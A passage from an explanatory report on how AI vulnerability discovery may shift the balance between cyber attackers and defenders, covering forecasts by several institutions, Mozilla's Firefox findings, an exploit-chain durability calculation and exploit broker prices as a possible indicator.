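Industrial sites have particular trouble keeping up with security fixes. Thapa and colleagues describe operators who have to run old equipment continuously, with few chances to test changes and slow approval procedures. A water company may have to wait for planned maintenance before it can restart a controller. Old and unusual equipment makes a plant expensive for attackers to learn, but it can also leave well-known flaws unfixed.

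### Who gains, and when?

Anthropic expects a dangerous period while AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, then a safer one once developers use AI to catch flaws before they release their software. The guest commentary for RUSI predicts much the same, and adds that once both sides have similar AI, the advantage will depend on areas where AI is weak, such as niche skills, insiders and operations against physical equipment. If so, sabotage would stay expensive while ordinary break-ins became cheap, and states with good engineers and spies would keep their lead.

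Thapa and colleagues are less hopeful about defenders. Attackers can use a new model as soon as it works, while operators of critical infrastructure have to show that it is safe, explain its decisions and keep a person in charge. They see this imbalance as structural, meaning it would remain even if everyone had the same models. AISI and the NCSC take a middle position in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, saying that organisations can keep the defender's advantage if they prepare now.

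These forecasts differ partly over whether software will run out of flaws worth exploiting. Mozilla's experience gives some reason to doubt that it will. It found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had two Firefox versions earlier with the older Opus 4.6. A new model may find flaws in software that seemed clean when an older model checked it. Defenders can stay ahead if they get each new model first, but they then have to write the fixes and get people to install them before open-weight models catch up.

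CSIS suggests that defenders aim to make complex exploits much less durable, which is less demanding than finding every flaw. Many of Mythos Preview's most damaging exploits combined several vulnerabilities, and blocking any one of them stops the attack until the attacker finds a replacement. Suppose an exploit needs four vulnerabilities, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of still working after a year. The exploit then has a 66 per cent chance of working, but only a 6 per cent chance if defenders reduce each vulnerability's chance to 50 per cent. This approach does not help against attacks that need only a stolen password or a single forgotten server.

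Brokers' prices could eventually show which effect is larger. If defenders are winning, exploits for products that update themselves quickly, such as browsers and phones, should become more expensive, while exploits for home routers and old industrial equipment, which owners seldom update, should become cheaper. The price lists that TrendAI compiled date from early 2026, before Glasswing began, so they can serve as a baseline.
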